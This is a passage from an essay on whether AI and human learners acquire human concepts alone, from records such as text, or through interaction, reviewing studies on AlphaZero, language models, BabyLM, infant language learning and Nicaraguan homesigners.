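Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. AlphaZero chooses its moves with a search that compares many possible continuations. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a direction in the network that scored higher along the continuation AlphaZero preferred than along worse ones. They used only positions in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move.

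The next test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves in such positions, trained on examples of a concept and then had to find the right moves in new positions. The researchers then kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games explained better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

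Four grandmasters, all among the best players in the world, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
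| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before being taught and 24 of 52 afterwards. That is a considerable improvement for so little teaching, but the sample is small, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. Without a comparison group that practised on other puzzles, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts themselves. The novelty test also compared AlphaZero with human games, which may not reveal everything human players know.

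The new ideas were mostly unusual combinations of familiar ones. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move weakens the black king's position enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players rely on rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, to decide which concepts are relevant in a position. AlphaZero never learned these rules. It shared many of the grandmasters' concepts but had a different prior about when to apply them.

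This result gives limited support to the case for the solitary learner. An agent that learns alone can acquire many human concepts, but it may also acquire concepts that people lack, and it may not use the human ones as people do. At least in chess, experts could learn some of the additional concepts from a handful of examples.

### How much the game supplied

AlphaZero's programmers divided the chess world into objects for it, so it did not have to discover what a piece is. Its input included twelve 8-by-8 grids, one for each kind of piece on each side. Marcus points out that the programmers also built in the rules and the search through possible moves. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick movements.

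The rules of chess determine much of what is worth noticing in the game. Any strong player has to recognise threats to the king, because checkmate ends the game, and will learn to value a queen above a pawn, because a queen can reach more squares. AlphaZero also had the same goal as human players. The overlap between its concepts and theirs shows that agents can develop similar concepts when they face the same problem, with the same objects and the same standard of success. Outside board games, a solitary learner may share none of these with people.

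The rules came from people, and *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* observes that nobody would group pieces of wood as "pawns" without a game to play with them. It argues that advanced systems will probably share human concepts of things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to differ from human ones, since people keep replacing theirs with more useful concepts.

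The case for the solitary learner is strongest for objects and physical regularities. A stone stays in one piece when it moves, falls when dropped and blocks the way, and these facts matter to almost any agent with a body. A solitary learner can find plenty of evidence for such concepts, and core knowledge could make them easier to learn. The concept of an agent with goals is an intermediate case. An inborn expectation could help a learner recognise other agents, but the learner would have to meet some before it could learn what they want.

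Conventions and norms fit the solitary learner's case much less well, because they exist only where agents maintain them. The natural abstraction hypothesis can partly account for them. Once Ana owns the north pasture, her ownership predicts where Ben's cattle will graze and whom a buyer will pay for the land, so it is relevant far away, much as a gear's rotation is. An observer therefore has good reason to learn the concept, but only after the herders have settled who owns what. Core knowledge leaves out much of what a norm involves. Spelke's system for agents includes intentions but no notion of communication, cooperation or sharing. A learner could use it to predict that Ben will stay out of the north pasture without understanding that he is obliged to.

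## The case for records: human text already carries human concepts

Core knowledge doesn't cover obligations, but people write about them constantly. Novels, court reports and letters describe who owed what to whom, who broke a promise and whether the excuse was good enough. A learner might therefore get human concepts from records, with no partner and little inborn machinery. The strongest case for this view comes from language models, which spend most of their training predicting the next word in text that people have written, with nobody answering them.

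### How predicting words passes on groupings

Suppose a model knows 1,000 nouns and has to predict the last word of "She sat down on the chair". If it considers all nouns equally likely, it needs about 10 bits of information to identify the word. If it has learned that writers usually put one of ten words here, including "chair", "stool" and "bench", it needs about 3.3 bits. The same ten words also appear after "he pulled up a", so treating them as a group helps the model predict both sentences. When the model later meets "pouffe" in one of these positions, it can guess that the word also fits the others. The model can learn the category of seats even if no sentence states it, because the category shaped which words the writers chose.

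Human text also contains evidence of norms. Suppose that in a story Ben promises to keep his cattle out of the north pasture, and Ana finds them there the next morning. A model that expects Ben to apologise, rather than Ana to thank him, has learned part of what a promise involves.

The child in Bengio's account also learned by predicting her father's words. A model trained only on text lacks the scene they were both looking at, but it gets far more words.

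The model learns a social prior this way, because the prior comes from other agents' signals. In the eight-shape example, a community with no word for "matching" would pass on its preference for "square" through its texts alone. But the writers cannot notice the model's mistakes, so the prior does not come from interaction.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the social origin of these models. It compares them to writing, print and markets, which let people use what others have found out. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Like a market price, the model is a lossy summary, so nobody could recover all the original information from it. Shalizi, one of the four authors, adds in an April 2025 blog post that culture always passes from mind to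 mind through something external, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. On this view, a language model changes how people pass on culture, as printing did.

Farrell and colleagues use the comparison to argue that large models are not intelligent agents. That judgement was about the systems of early 2025, and their claim about where a model's concepts come from doesn't depend on it. If that claim is right, a language model is about as far from a solitary learner as a machine can be without having a partner to communicate with.

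### Learning from descriptions of patterns

An experiment with simple grids shows that human descriptions can pass on a human bias. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, 2022) first had to find out which patterns people expect. They used 4-by-4 grids of red and white tiles, which allow 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 patterns.

1. A participant saw a board with one tile covered and guessed its colour, on the assumption that a very simple rule had produced the board.
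2. The next participant got the resulting board with a different tile covered, and so on down a long chain of people.
3. Patterns that people find natural turned up most often in the chain. The researchers kept the 500 most frequent.
4. For comparison, they trained a small neural network to guess covered tiles on these boards, which it did with over 99% accuracy, and let it produce boards by the same procedure. These control boards had similar statistics but no human had chosen them.

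An agent then played a search game in which it started with one red tile showing and had to uncover the other red tiles while turning over as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human boards than on the control boards, but the agent did better on the control boards, even though it had trained only on human ones. It had apparently learned something different from what people see in the patterns.

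Next, the researchers made agents predict a description of the hidden board while they played. Some had to predict human descriptions, such as "like an uneven U shape" or "An axe", which a language network had converted into lists of numbers. Others had to predict descriptions that listed the row and column of every red tile.

| What the agent also had to predict | Boards on which it did better |
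|---|---|
| Nothing | Control |
| The board itself | No clear difference |
| Lists of coordinates | Control |
| Human descriptions | Human |
| Drawing programs made of basic commands | No clear difference |
| Drawing programs with reusable parts | Human |

The agent that predicted human descriptions did better on the human boards than the agent that predicted nothing extra, but worse on the control boards. It had therefore acquired a bias, not just more skill. The benefit came from how people grouped the tiles, not from the amount of information, because a list of coordinates identifies a board completely and a description like "An axe" does not.

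The last two rows complicate the case for text. A system called DreamCoder searched for short programs that draw each board by moving a pen. In one version, it could save a recurring sequence as a new command, much as people have a word for a U shape. Agents that predicted these programs acquired the human bias without any human descriptions. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs of this kind, but the correlation was only 0.18.

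A solitary learner could compress patterns without anyone's help, but people chose the boards DreamCoder worked on and designed its pen commands. The boards were therefore a record of human expectations. The experiment suggests that words are only one of several kinds of record that can carry human concepts.

### One child's recordings

Kumar and colleagues' agents learned from 500 boards, each with around ten descriptions. Children learn words from speech that is often vague or about something else. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a network could learn from recordings of such speech. A child had worn a head-mounted camera on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the researchers used 61 hours of the video, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

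Their network turns each video frame into a list of numbers *v* and each utterance into a list *u* of the same length. In training, it gets a batch of frames and utterances and has to match them up. For frame *i*, the error is

−log [exp(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>·*u*<sub>*i*</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>·*u*<sub>*j*</sub>/τ)],

where the product *v*·*u* is large if the two lists are similar, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all utterances in the batch. The error falls when a frame resembles the words spoken at that moment more than it resembles other words. To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures to choose from.

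| Training data | Frames from the child's video, 22 concepts | New pictures of objects, 64 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The child's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with frames and speech randomly re-paired | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| 400 million pictures and texts from the web (a network called CLIP) | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| None (guessing) | 25% | 25% |

The network had no built-in assumptions about what words mean and no partner, yet it learned many of the words. It did nearly as well as CLIP on images from the child's own surroundings, but much worse on pictures of single objects against a white background. The concepts were mostly things one can point at, such as balls, cars and stairs. Vong and colleagues do not address how words connect with beliefs and intentions.

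Vong's network went over its recordings many times, which a child cannot do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) showed that a network can also learn words in a single pass through the video in its original order, though it learned less well and used a large store of earlier moments to replay. In *Objects Before Words* (2026), a bias towards picking out and tracking objects before linking them to words raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Nativists expect this kind of head start to help, but the gain here was modest.

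However, the recordings included social interaction, so the network learned from other people's joint attention. The child turned towards interesting things, and adults talked about what the child was doing. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement implicitly helped the network.

It is hard to tell from one child how much this matters. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate networks on recordings of three children, using automatic transcripts. The best networks for two of the children scored 51% and 49% on 41 concepts, while the best for the third scored 43%. After watching some of the third child's videos, Vong and Lake suspected that this network did worse because the parents' conversations often had nothing to do with what the child was seeing, but they did not test this. If they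 are right, a network learns more from recorded speech when the speakers were attending to the same things as the child, even though the network itself shares attention with no one.

### How closely models' judgements match people's

Psychologists often use an odd-one-out task to compare whole systems of concepts. A participant sees three objects, such as a dog, a cat and a hammer, and picks the one that fits least. With 1,854 objects there are about 1.06 billion possible triples, too many to ask about. Researchers therefore look for a short list of numbers for each object, such that the similarities between lists predict people's choices. If dog and cat have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 1, the predicted probability that a participant picks the hammer is e<sup>3</sup>/(e<sup>3</sup> + e + e), or 79%.

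*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and others that used 4.7 million such judgements to compare people with two early chat models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. For people and for each model, 66 numbers per object were enough to account for the judgements. Most of the numbers had an obvious meaning, such as how animal-like an object is or whether it has a fine-grained pattern, and the models' numbers aligned strongly with the human ones. According to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), what language models learn from predicting text also predicts people's judgements and matches patterns of human brain activity.

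Text alone seems to carry some parts of a concept better than others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models agreed well with people on aspects such as emotion, but less well on how things look, sound or feel and how people move when using them. GPT-4, which had also learned from pictures, came closer to people's ratings on these, even for touch, which pictures don't record directly.

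Newer models still differ from people on harder comparisons. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested multimodal embedding models, which turn both images and texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. The models agreed with people 58.5% to 63.5% of the time when comparing images. Agreement fell to between 51.5% and 56.1% when they compared images with texts, and for some models it was below half when they compared texts with each other. The image and text comparisons numbered only 100 each, so small differences between models mean little. People also vary in their judgements, and embedding models are not the most capable systems. But the result fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that networks agree with one another on broad categories and much less on finer distinctions.

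More records can narrow the gap. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, started from the 66 numbers that summarise people's odd-one-out choices. For each triple, they identified the property that had mattered most and turned it into a sentence explaining the choice. Models trained on these sentences became more consistent with people's judgements and stayed competitive on standard tests. Their inner representations also became more similar to the brain activity of people looking at photographs. This improvement needed human data but no interaction, since the people who had made the judgements never responded to the models.

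### Students with a teacher

A fair test of interaction would give two learners the same amount of language and let only one of them talk to a partner. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, comes close. A person might hear that many words while growing up. In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, in which a larger teacher model could correct a student model, score its output or write new text in response to it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the track's rules and results. The teacher's words counted towards the student's 100 million, and the student could not see the teacher's internal numbers or word probabilities.

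| Model | Partner | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, the best starting model from the organisers | None | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |
| BLaLM, the best new model in the 100-million-word text-only track | None | 23.6 | 54.4 | 39.0 |
| BLM, the winner of the interaction track | Scores its stories | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-2 with a teacher | Corrects its texts | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
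| GPT-2 | None | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |

The human-likeness score measures, among other things, whether a model assigns low probability to the words where human readers slow down. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on natural text.

The two GPT-2 rows are the most informative to compare because both models have the same design. One model repeatedly continued a passage from the training texts, and a teacher model rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. This student scored 3.3 points higher than the other on human-likeness and 1.3 points lower on language tasks. Interaction may therefore have helped a little, but the two training schedules also differed. The teacher was a Llama model trained on vastly more text than any student was allowed, so some of the benefit could have come from that text rather than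 from the interaction.

For the 2026 round, the organisers merged the interaction track into the text-only tracks, where teachers are now optional. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that the track had attracted too few entries and that none had outperformed the models in the main text-only track. Only four groups took part in 2025, so the results are weak evidence for ruling interaction out.

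Unlike a record, a partner can adapt to the learner. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, tested whether this helps a student model trained on 100 million words. Further training on a new set of dialogue examples made the student's replies more grammatical and coherent, but teachers that adjusted their language to the student brought only limited additional gains.

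### Feedback like a parent's

Artificial teachers may give the wrong kind of feedback. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) used transcripts of real conversations between children and caregivers. They trained small language models on what the caregivers said, and separate programs to predict how a caregiver would react to an utterance. These programs then rewarded the sentences that the language models produced. The table shows the change in the share of grammatical sentences, in percentage points, for models first trained on one million or ten million words.

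| What earned a reward | One million words | Ten million words |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver would reuse the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| The caregiver would not ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| The caregiver would respond warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| The caregiver would stay on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

None of the rewards based on natural feedback reliably helped the models tell a grammatical sentence from a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. A reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did help, so the method could have worked. The natural feedback seems to have changed the models' output more than their grammatical knowledge.

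Rewarding the model for drawing on-topic replies may have done harm because a parent can stay on topic while correcting a child's mistake. When a child says "he goed home", a parent may answer "yes, he went home", so a model rewarded for such replies may learn to make the errors that prompt them. The child hears "went" and can learn from it, but the model received only a number, without the words that contained the correction. The experiment therefore tested a very limited form of interaction, in which the partner was a prediction based on old transcripts.

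Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, compared training a model on recorded replies with giving it feedback on its own replies. The model had already trained on ten million words of dialogue between children and caregivers. Given a caregiver's sentence, it could tell the child's real reply from a random one of the same length 64.3% of the time. Further training on pairs of real and random replies raised this to 68.4%. When the model instead produced its own replies and received rewards based on another language model, its accuracy fell to between 60.6% and 63.7%. The test favoured training on recorded replies because it closely resembled that training. Neither method improved the model's grammar scores.

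Most of these tests measure grammar rather than concepts. Padovani and colleagues also describe a vocabulary study by Ma and others, in which a student model wrote continuations of texts and was rewarded according to how advanced they seemed compared with those of a better-trained teacher. The student learned words better than an ordinary language model did. So the fact that interaction didn't improve grammar scores is weak evidence about whether it would help with word meanings.

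### Ratings as a limited form of interaction

The language models that people use every day have had some interaction during training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on human feedback. People compare two of its answers and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

*P*(A is chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

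If one answer scores a point higher than another, raters should prefer it 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Farrell and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people do this rating work, and count it as another way human judgement enters the models.

The raters are partners under the definition of interaction because they respond to what the learner says, but their responses carry little information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, even if each answer is 300 words long. It doesn't show which words made the difference, and the model has no way to query the raters about it. The model also gets most of its practice with the reward model, which summarizes choices people made earlier, so the raters' reactions soon become another record.

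Even so, ratings can establish which meaning of a word a model should apply. Human texts use the word "harm" for broken bones, hurt feelings and lost profits. A model has to capture all these uses to predict text well, but learning to predict them does not settle which one should count when a user asks it to avoid harm. Raters can settle this by repeatedly preferring answers that follow one reading, much as explanations settled which property Lampinen's agents went by. Feedback may therefore affect which concept a model applies more than which concepts it has. The small models of Liu and colleagues showed a similar pattern in grammar, where rewards changed the sentences they produced but not their success at recognising errors.

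Training with human feedback also weakens some of the evidence for records. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both been trained this way before researchers compared their judgements with people's. Their agreement with people may come mostly from text, but those comparisons do not separate the effect of text from that of feedback.

### What nobody wrote down

Critics of the case for records object that records leave things out, and that a learner with only records has nobody to correct it. For example, the network that learned from one child's video also linked the word "hand" to sand, because the adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing in sand. A parent who heard a child call sand "hand" could have corrected the mistake in one sentence.

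The usual reply is that a larger record would also expose a learner's mistakes. Suppose a wrong reading of a word differs from the right one in a fraction *f* of the situations that people record. If the situations are independent, the chance that *n* of them fail to expose the mistake is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A mistake that shows up once in a million situations would have a 96% chance of going unexposed in 37,500 utterances, the size of the child's record, but less than a 1 in 10<sup>170</sup> chance in 400 million picture-text pairs, the number CLIP had. CLIP scored 99.4% on pictures of single objects, while the network trained on the child's record scored 34.7%, which fits this reply. But on frames from the child's video, CLIP was only about five percentage points better, and Vong and Lake report that it also had trouble with "hand" there. Some of those frames may be too ambiguous for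 any learner.

One reply is that scale can make up for the lack of a partner, though it takes more data. A learner may need millions of written examples to pick up what a partner could explain in one sentence. A machine with access to most of what people have written can learn from that many examples, but a child cannot. Charpentier and colleagues mention a study in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying too little. The models improved with scale. Children also have bodies, families and years of experience, so the study does not show that they did better because they had partners.

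Scale helps only if *f* is greater than zero. People seldom write down what everyone around them can see and feel, which may be why the text-based models did worst on sensation and movement. Pictures and video, which are also records, fill part of that gap. New situations are harder to cover, and Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be least accurate where their data contain few or no similar cases. For example, if a program makes a promise and someone then runs two copies of it, human writing about promises offers little guidance on which copy has to keep it. There would be no human concept for the model to learn until people agreed on an answer.

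Conventions can also change after the record ends. If Ana and Ben swap pastures tomorrow, no existing text will mention it. A language model can handle the change without further training, but somebody has to state it in the model's instructions. One sentence is enough, because the training text already shows what people usually mean by a swap.

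## Evidence from people: which concepts fail to appear without partners or a shared language

The network trained on one child's video learned many words without a partner, but a baby may not be able to do the same. Psychologists have tested this by teaching some infants in person and others through recordings. They have also studied people who grew up among family and friends but did not fully share a language with them. These cases show how much people can learn from others when they have few words in common.

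### Mandarin in person and on DVD

Young infants can hear the differences between speech sounds in any language. Between 6 and 12 months, they become much worse at this for languages they don't hear. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether American infants could regain the ability and whether they needed a live speaker to do so.

Infants about nine months old from English-speaking homes attended twelve 25-minute laboratory sessions over four weeks. In each session, a native Mandarin speaker read to them for ten minutes and played with them for fifteen, often making eye contact and using their names. A control group had similar sessions in English.

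The researchers then tested the infants on two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. One reaches full loudness after about 30 milliseconds and the other after about 100. Each infant heard one of them repeatedly and learned that a mechanical toy would move when the sound changed. An infant who turned towards the toy at the right moment had heard the difference. Infants who had heard Mandarin were right 65.7% of the time and those who had heard only English 56.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants who had grown up with the language in Taiwan.

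Another 32 infants got the same material from DVDs, half of them with pictures and half with sound alone. Neither group learned the contrast.

The live groups were small, because only 21 of the 32 infants who started finished the experiment. A lack of examples of the sounds can't explain why infants didn't learn from the recordings. The infants in the live sessions heard about 33,000 Mandarin syllables on average, including more than 2,000 examples of the two they were later tested on, and the DVDs presented the same material.

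Infants can learn from recordings when the pattern is easier to find. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* (Hadley, Rost and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with artificial sounds on a scale from "d" to "t". Six-month-olds who mostly heard sounds near the two ends of the scale could later tell the ends apart, but those who mostly heard sounds from the middle could not. The distribution of the sounds was enough to give the infants either two categories or one. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, infants also regained the ability to distinguish faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms by listening to a CD at home. A live partner may therefore matter most when the pattern is hard to find in natural speech, as Kuhl and colleagues suspected.

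### Information or excitement

It is still unclear what the live speaker added. Blakemore (2010), in *The Developing Social Brain*, suggests that the speaker may have held the infants' attention, adapted to each infant, or shown what she was talking about by pointing and looking at it. If she only kept the infants alert, a learner with another source of motivation would lose nothing by being alone.

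Kuhl has since proposed that social contact acts as a gate for infants' learning. On this account, infants learn from the statistics of what they hear, while a partner directs their attention, raises their arousal and supplies the right information at the right time (Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek, 2024, *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*).

A later experiment suggests that arousal accounts for part of the effect. In *Two Are Better Than One* (2018), Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl let nine-month-olds start foreign-language video clips by touching a screen. Measurements of brain activity showed that infants learned better with another infant than alone, though the other infant presumably knew no more of the language. According to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018), the researchers concluded that company increases arousal, which increases learning.

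Arousal alone doesn't explain why timing matters. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which some nine-month-olds got responses from their mothers as they babbled, while others heard recorded responses out of step with their babbling. Only the infants who got timely responses changed their babbling to resemble their mothers' speech. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek report that mothers in 11 countries usually respond within two seconds.

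What the partner talks about also matters. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek describe a study by Tomasello and a colleague in which toddlers learned an object's name better if the adult named what they were already attending to than if the adult redirected their attention. In another study, researchers trained parents from poorer households to notice what interested their one-year-olds and talk about it. Six months later, the children's vocabulary was about four months ahead of that of similar children whose parents had no training. Talking about what the child is already attending to solves part of the "gavagai" problem, because it leaves fewer things the word could refer to.

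Adults may depend less on a partner. In *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning*, Yusa, Kim and colleagues (2017) taught Japanese Sign Language to 46 adults over ten 80-minute classes. A deaf signer taught 22 of them, and the other 24 watched DVDs of the same lessons. The two groups were equally good at judging whether sentences were grammatical, although only the group with the live teacher showed increased activity in a brain region that native speakers use for grammar. Perhaps learners who can concentrate on a recording no longer need somebody to hold their attention.

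### Learning a word from a screen

Video calls let researchers separate a partner's responses from her presence in the room. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) used them to test 176 toddlers. A woman showed each child two unfamiliar objects, put one in an opaque bucket and the other in a transparent bin, looked into one and said "I see a modi!" The child had to work out from her gaze which object she meant. Another researcher then brought the real objects and asked the child for the modi.

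| How the woman appeared | Age 24 months | Age 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responding to the child | Learned the word | Learned the word |
| In the room, following a fixed script | Did not learn | Learned the word |
| On live video, responding to the child | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| On recorded video | Did not learn | Did not learn |

The woman's responses helped the younger children when she was in the room, but they did not make up for her being on a screen. The children may have had trouble connecting a picture on a screen with an object on the table. They also had no experience of video calls, which were still uncommon when the researchers collected the data. In earlier work that Troseth and colleagues cite, two-year-olds used information from a woman on live video to find a hidden object after she had chatted and played with them for five minutes. *Effects of screen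 exposure on young children's cognitive development* also reports that young children can learn from video calls.

A child may not need to take part in a conversation to learn a word from it. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers saw a speaker name an object either for them or for another adult. They were more likely to learn the word as onlookers than when the speaker addressed them, both in person and on video. This weakens the case that learning requires a partner who responds to the learner, though the onlookers still saw somebody respond to the speaker.

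Parents in some communities speak very little to their children. The Tsimane' are an Indigenous people of farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that Tsimane' parents speak to their children for less than one minute per daylight hour, about a sixth as much as working-class parents in Boston. After the age of three, Tsimane' children hear most of their language from other children.

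Tsimane' children still learn to talk, so a child can evidently learn a language with far less direct speech from adults than American children usually get. When Boni and colleagues gave 100 Tsimane' children, aged 4 to 11, a few examples of things like vegetables or body parts and asked for more, 89 could add to the list. However, these children have playmates who respond to them, so they are not learning alone.

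### Signals that someone is teaching

Infants may be born ready to learn from teachers, an idea Gergely Csibra and György Gergely call natural pedagogy. As *Do the Eyes Have It?* (Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021), a review of 77 papers on infants and eye gaze, describes the theory, infants are born sensitive to signals that somebody is addressing them, such as eye contact, a special tone of voice or their own name. These signals make them especially receptive to whatever comes next. This would be a social prior, an inborn expectation that the world contains people with something to teach.

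Such a prior could also influence what kind of fact a learner learns. Yoon and others showed nine-month-olds videos of an adult who either greeted them and pointed at an object or reached for the object without making eye contact. After the greeting, infants remembered which object they had seen but not where it had been, and after the reach they remembered only where it had been. An object's location soon changes, but its appearance helps to identify other things of the same kind, so infants may have taken the greeting as a sign that they were about to be taught about a kind of thing.

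Okumura and others ran a similar experiment and replicated only half of this result. Infants again favoured the object's identity after a greeting, but they did not favour its location without one. Infants may not need to be addressed personally. *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* reports that nine-month-olds processed objects differently when they encountered them during an interaction, and that it made no difference whether they took part or only watched two other people.

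On a simpler account, gaze helps infants learn by directing their attention. Çetinçelik and colleagues describe a study in which infants' sustained attention to an object predicted their later vocabulary whether or not a parent was also looking at it. Joint attention without the infant's sustained attention did not predict later vocabulary. In another study, nine-month-olds learned about patterns among objects from a rectangle that directed their attention as well as from a person's gaze.

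But some infants seem to treat cues from people differently from other cues. Infants of 18 months followed a robot's gaze but learned new words only from a human. Two-year-olds took a new word to mean the object an adult was looking at, even when another object was lit up and rotating. Çetinçelik and colleagues conclude that gaze helps infants mainly by increasing arousal, attention and memory, and that it does this better than simpler cues. They add that too few studies have compared gaze with simpler cues directly, and that gaze may become a true sign of communication only gradually, over the first two years. Natural pedagogy may therefore describe something infants learn rather than something they are born with.

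Even if the theory is right, it doesn't show that a learner needs live interaction. The infants in Yoon's experiment watched videos, so the adult who greeted them could not respond to anything they did.

### Company without a common language

A homesigner is a deaf person who has no access to a spoken or sign language and communicates with hearing relatives through a self-made gesture system. Homesigners are sociable and have friends and jobs, and their gestures have some of the structure of a language. But their relatives use the gestures only with them and don't fully master the system. Homesigners therefore have partners but no community that shares their language.

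In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua on what other people see, want and believe. They compared the homesigners with hearing Spanish speakers who had almost no schooling, and with early signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to create among themselves at a special school in Managua around 1980.

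In the simplest test, the participant and the experimenter sat on opposite sides of two pictures placed back to back, such as a cat and a cap, and the participant had to indicate which one the experimenter saw. In a harder version, both looked at a toy truck or a mug from opposite sides, and the participant had to pick the photograph that showed the experimenter's view. In a third test, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, replaced the duck with a truck while the photograph developed face down, and asked what the photograph would show.

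The tests of mistaken belief required hardly any language. In one, the participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and found that those cookies were ceramic. Then a newcomer who had not seen this arrived, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. The other test used a matchbox containing a key. The participant had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the box with a candle or a padlock. Some trials used cigarettes and a lockbox instead.

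| | Homesigners | Early Nicaraguan signers | Unschooled Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Average schooling | 0.5 years | 10.5 years | 0.4 years |
| Contact with a shared language | None | From age 2 to 5 | From birth |
| Which picture the other person sees | All passed | All passed | All passed |
| How an object looks from the other side | Similar scores | Similar scores | Similar scores |
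| What the hidden photograph shows | All passed | All passed | All 7 tested passed |
| Ceramic cookies | 0 passed | 3 passed | 4 passed |
| Key in the matchbox | 0 passed | 1 passed | 3 passed |

The homesigners wrongly predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies and match the matchbox with the lock. They had not forgotten the tricks, because otherwise they would have gone by appearances and given the right answer by accident. Practice rounds with stickers showed that they also understood that other people can have different tastes. Once the newcomer had discovered a trick, the homesigners predicted the next choice correctly.

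They made mistakes only while the newcomer believed something false. The program that inferred Alice's preferences from her route made a similar mistake, because it assumed she knew which buildings were unlocked. The homesigners had been watching people for an average of more than 30 years. Gagne and Coppola suggest that homesigners understand that seeing something leads to knowing it, but may not understand that someone who hasn't seen it doesn't know it.

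### What four people can show

The groups are so small that chance could explain the difference. Seven of the 18 participants passed the cookie test. If passes were distributed at random, all four homesigners would fail the cookie test 11% of the time and the matchbox test 33% of the time. One homesigner also had trouble imagining how objects looked from the other side and, like one of the Spanish speakers, mostly chose his or her own view.

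A lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish speakers had no more schooling than the homesigners and half of them passed the cookie test. The other half failed despite having spoken a full language all their lives, so language did not guarantee success. Gagne and Coppola note that these Spanish speakers spent most of their time among familiar people, who tend to fill in gaps in one another's understanding. They also acknowledge that using hearing experimenters may have affected the results. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they could not have seen, and may come to overestimate what hearing people know.

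Other research on deaf people strengthens the evidence for a link with language. Deaf children whose parents sign with them from birth understand other people's minds about as well as hearing children do, while deaf children who gain access to language late are often delayed, so deafness itself is not the cause of the delay. In Nicaragua, younger signers who learned the language from the first group used more verbs for mental states, such as "know" and "believe", and did better on tests of mistaken belief. Members of the first group also improved on some tests over two years as they encountered more of these verbs. But five of the six signers in Gagne and Coppola's study had taken the same cookie and matchbox tests ten years earlier, and their results had not improved after another decade of social life.

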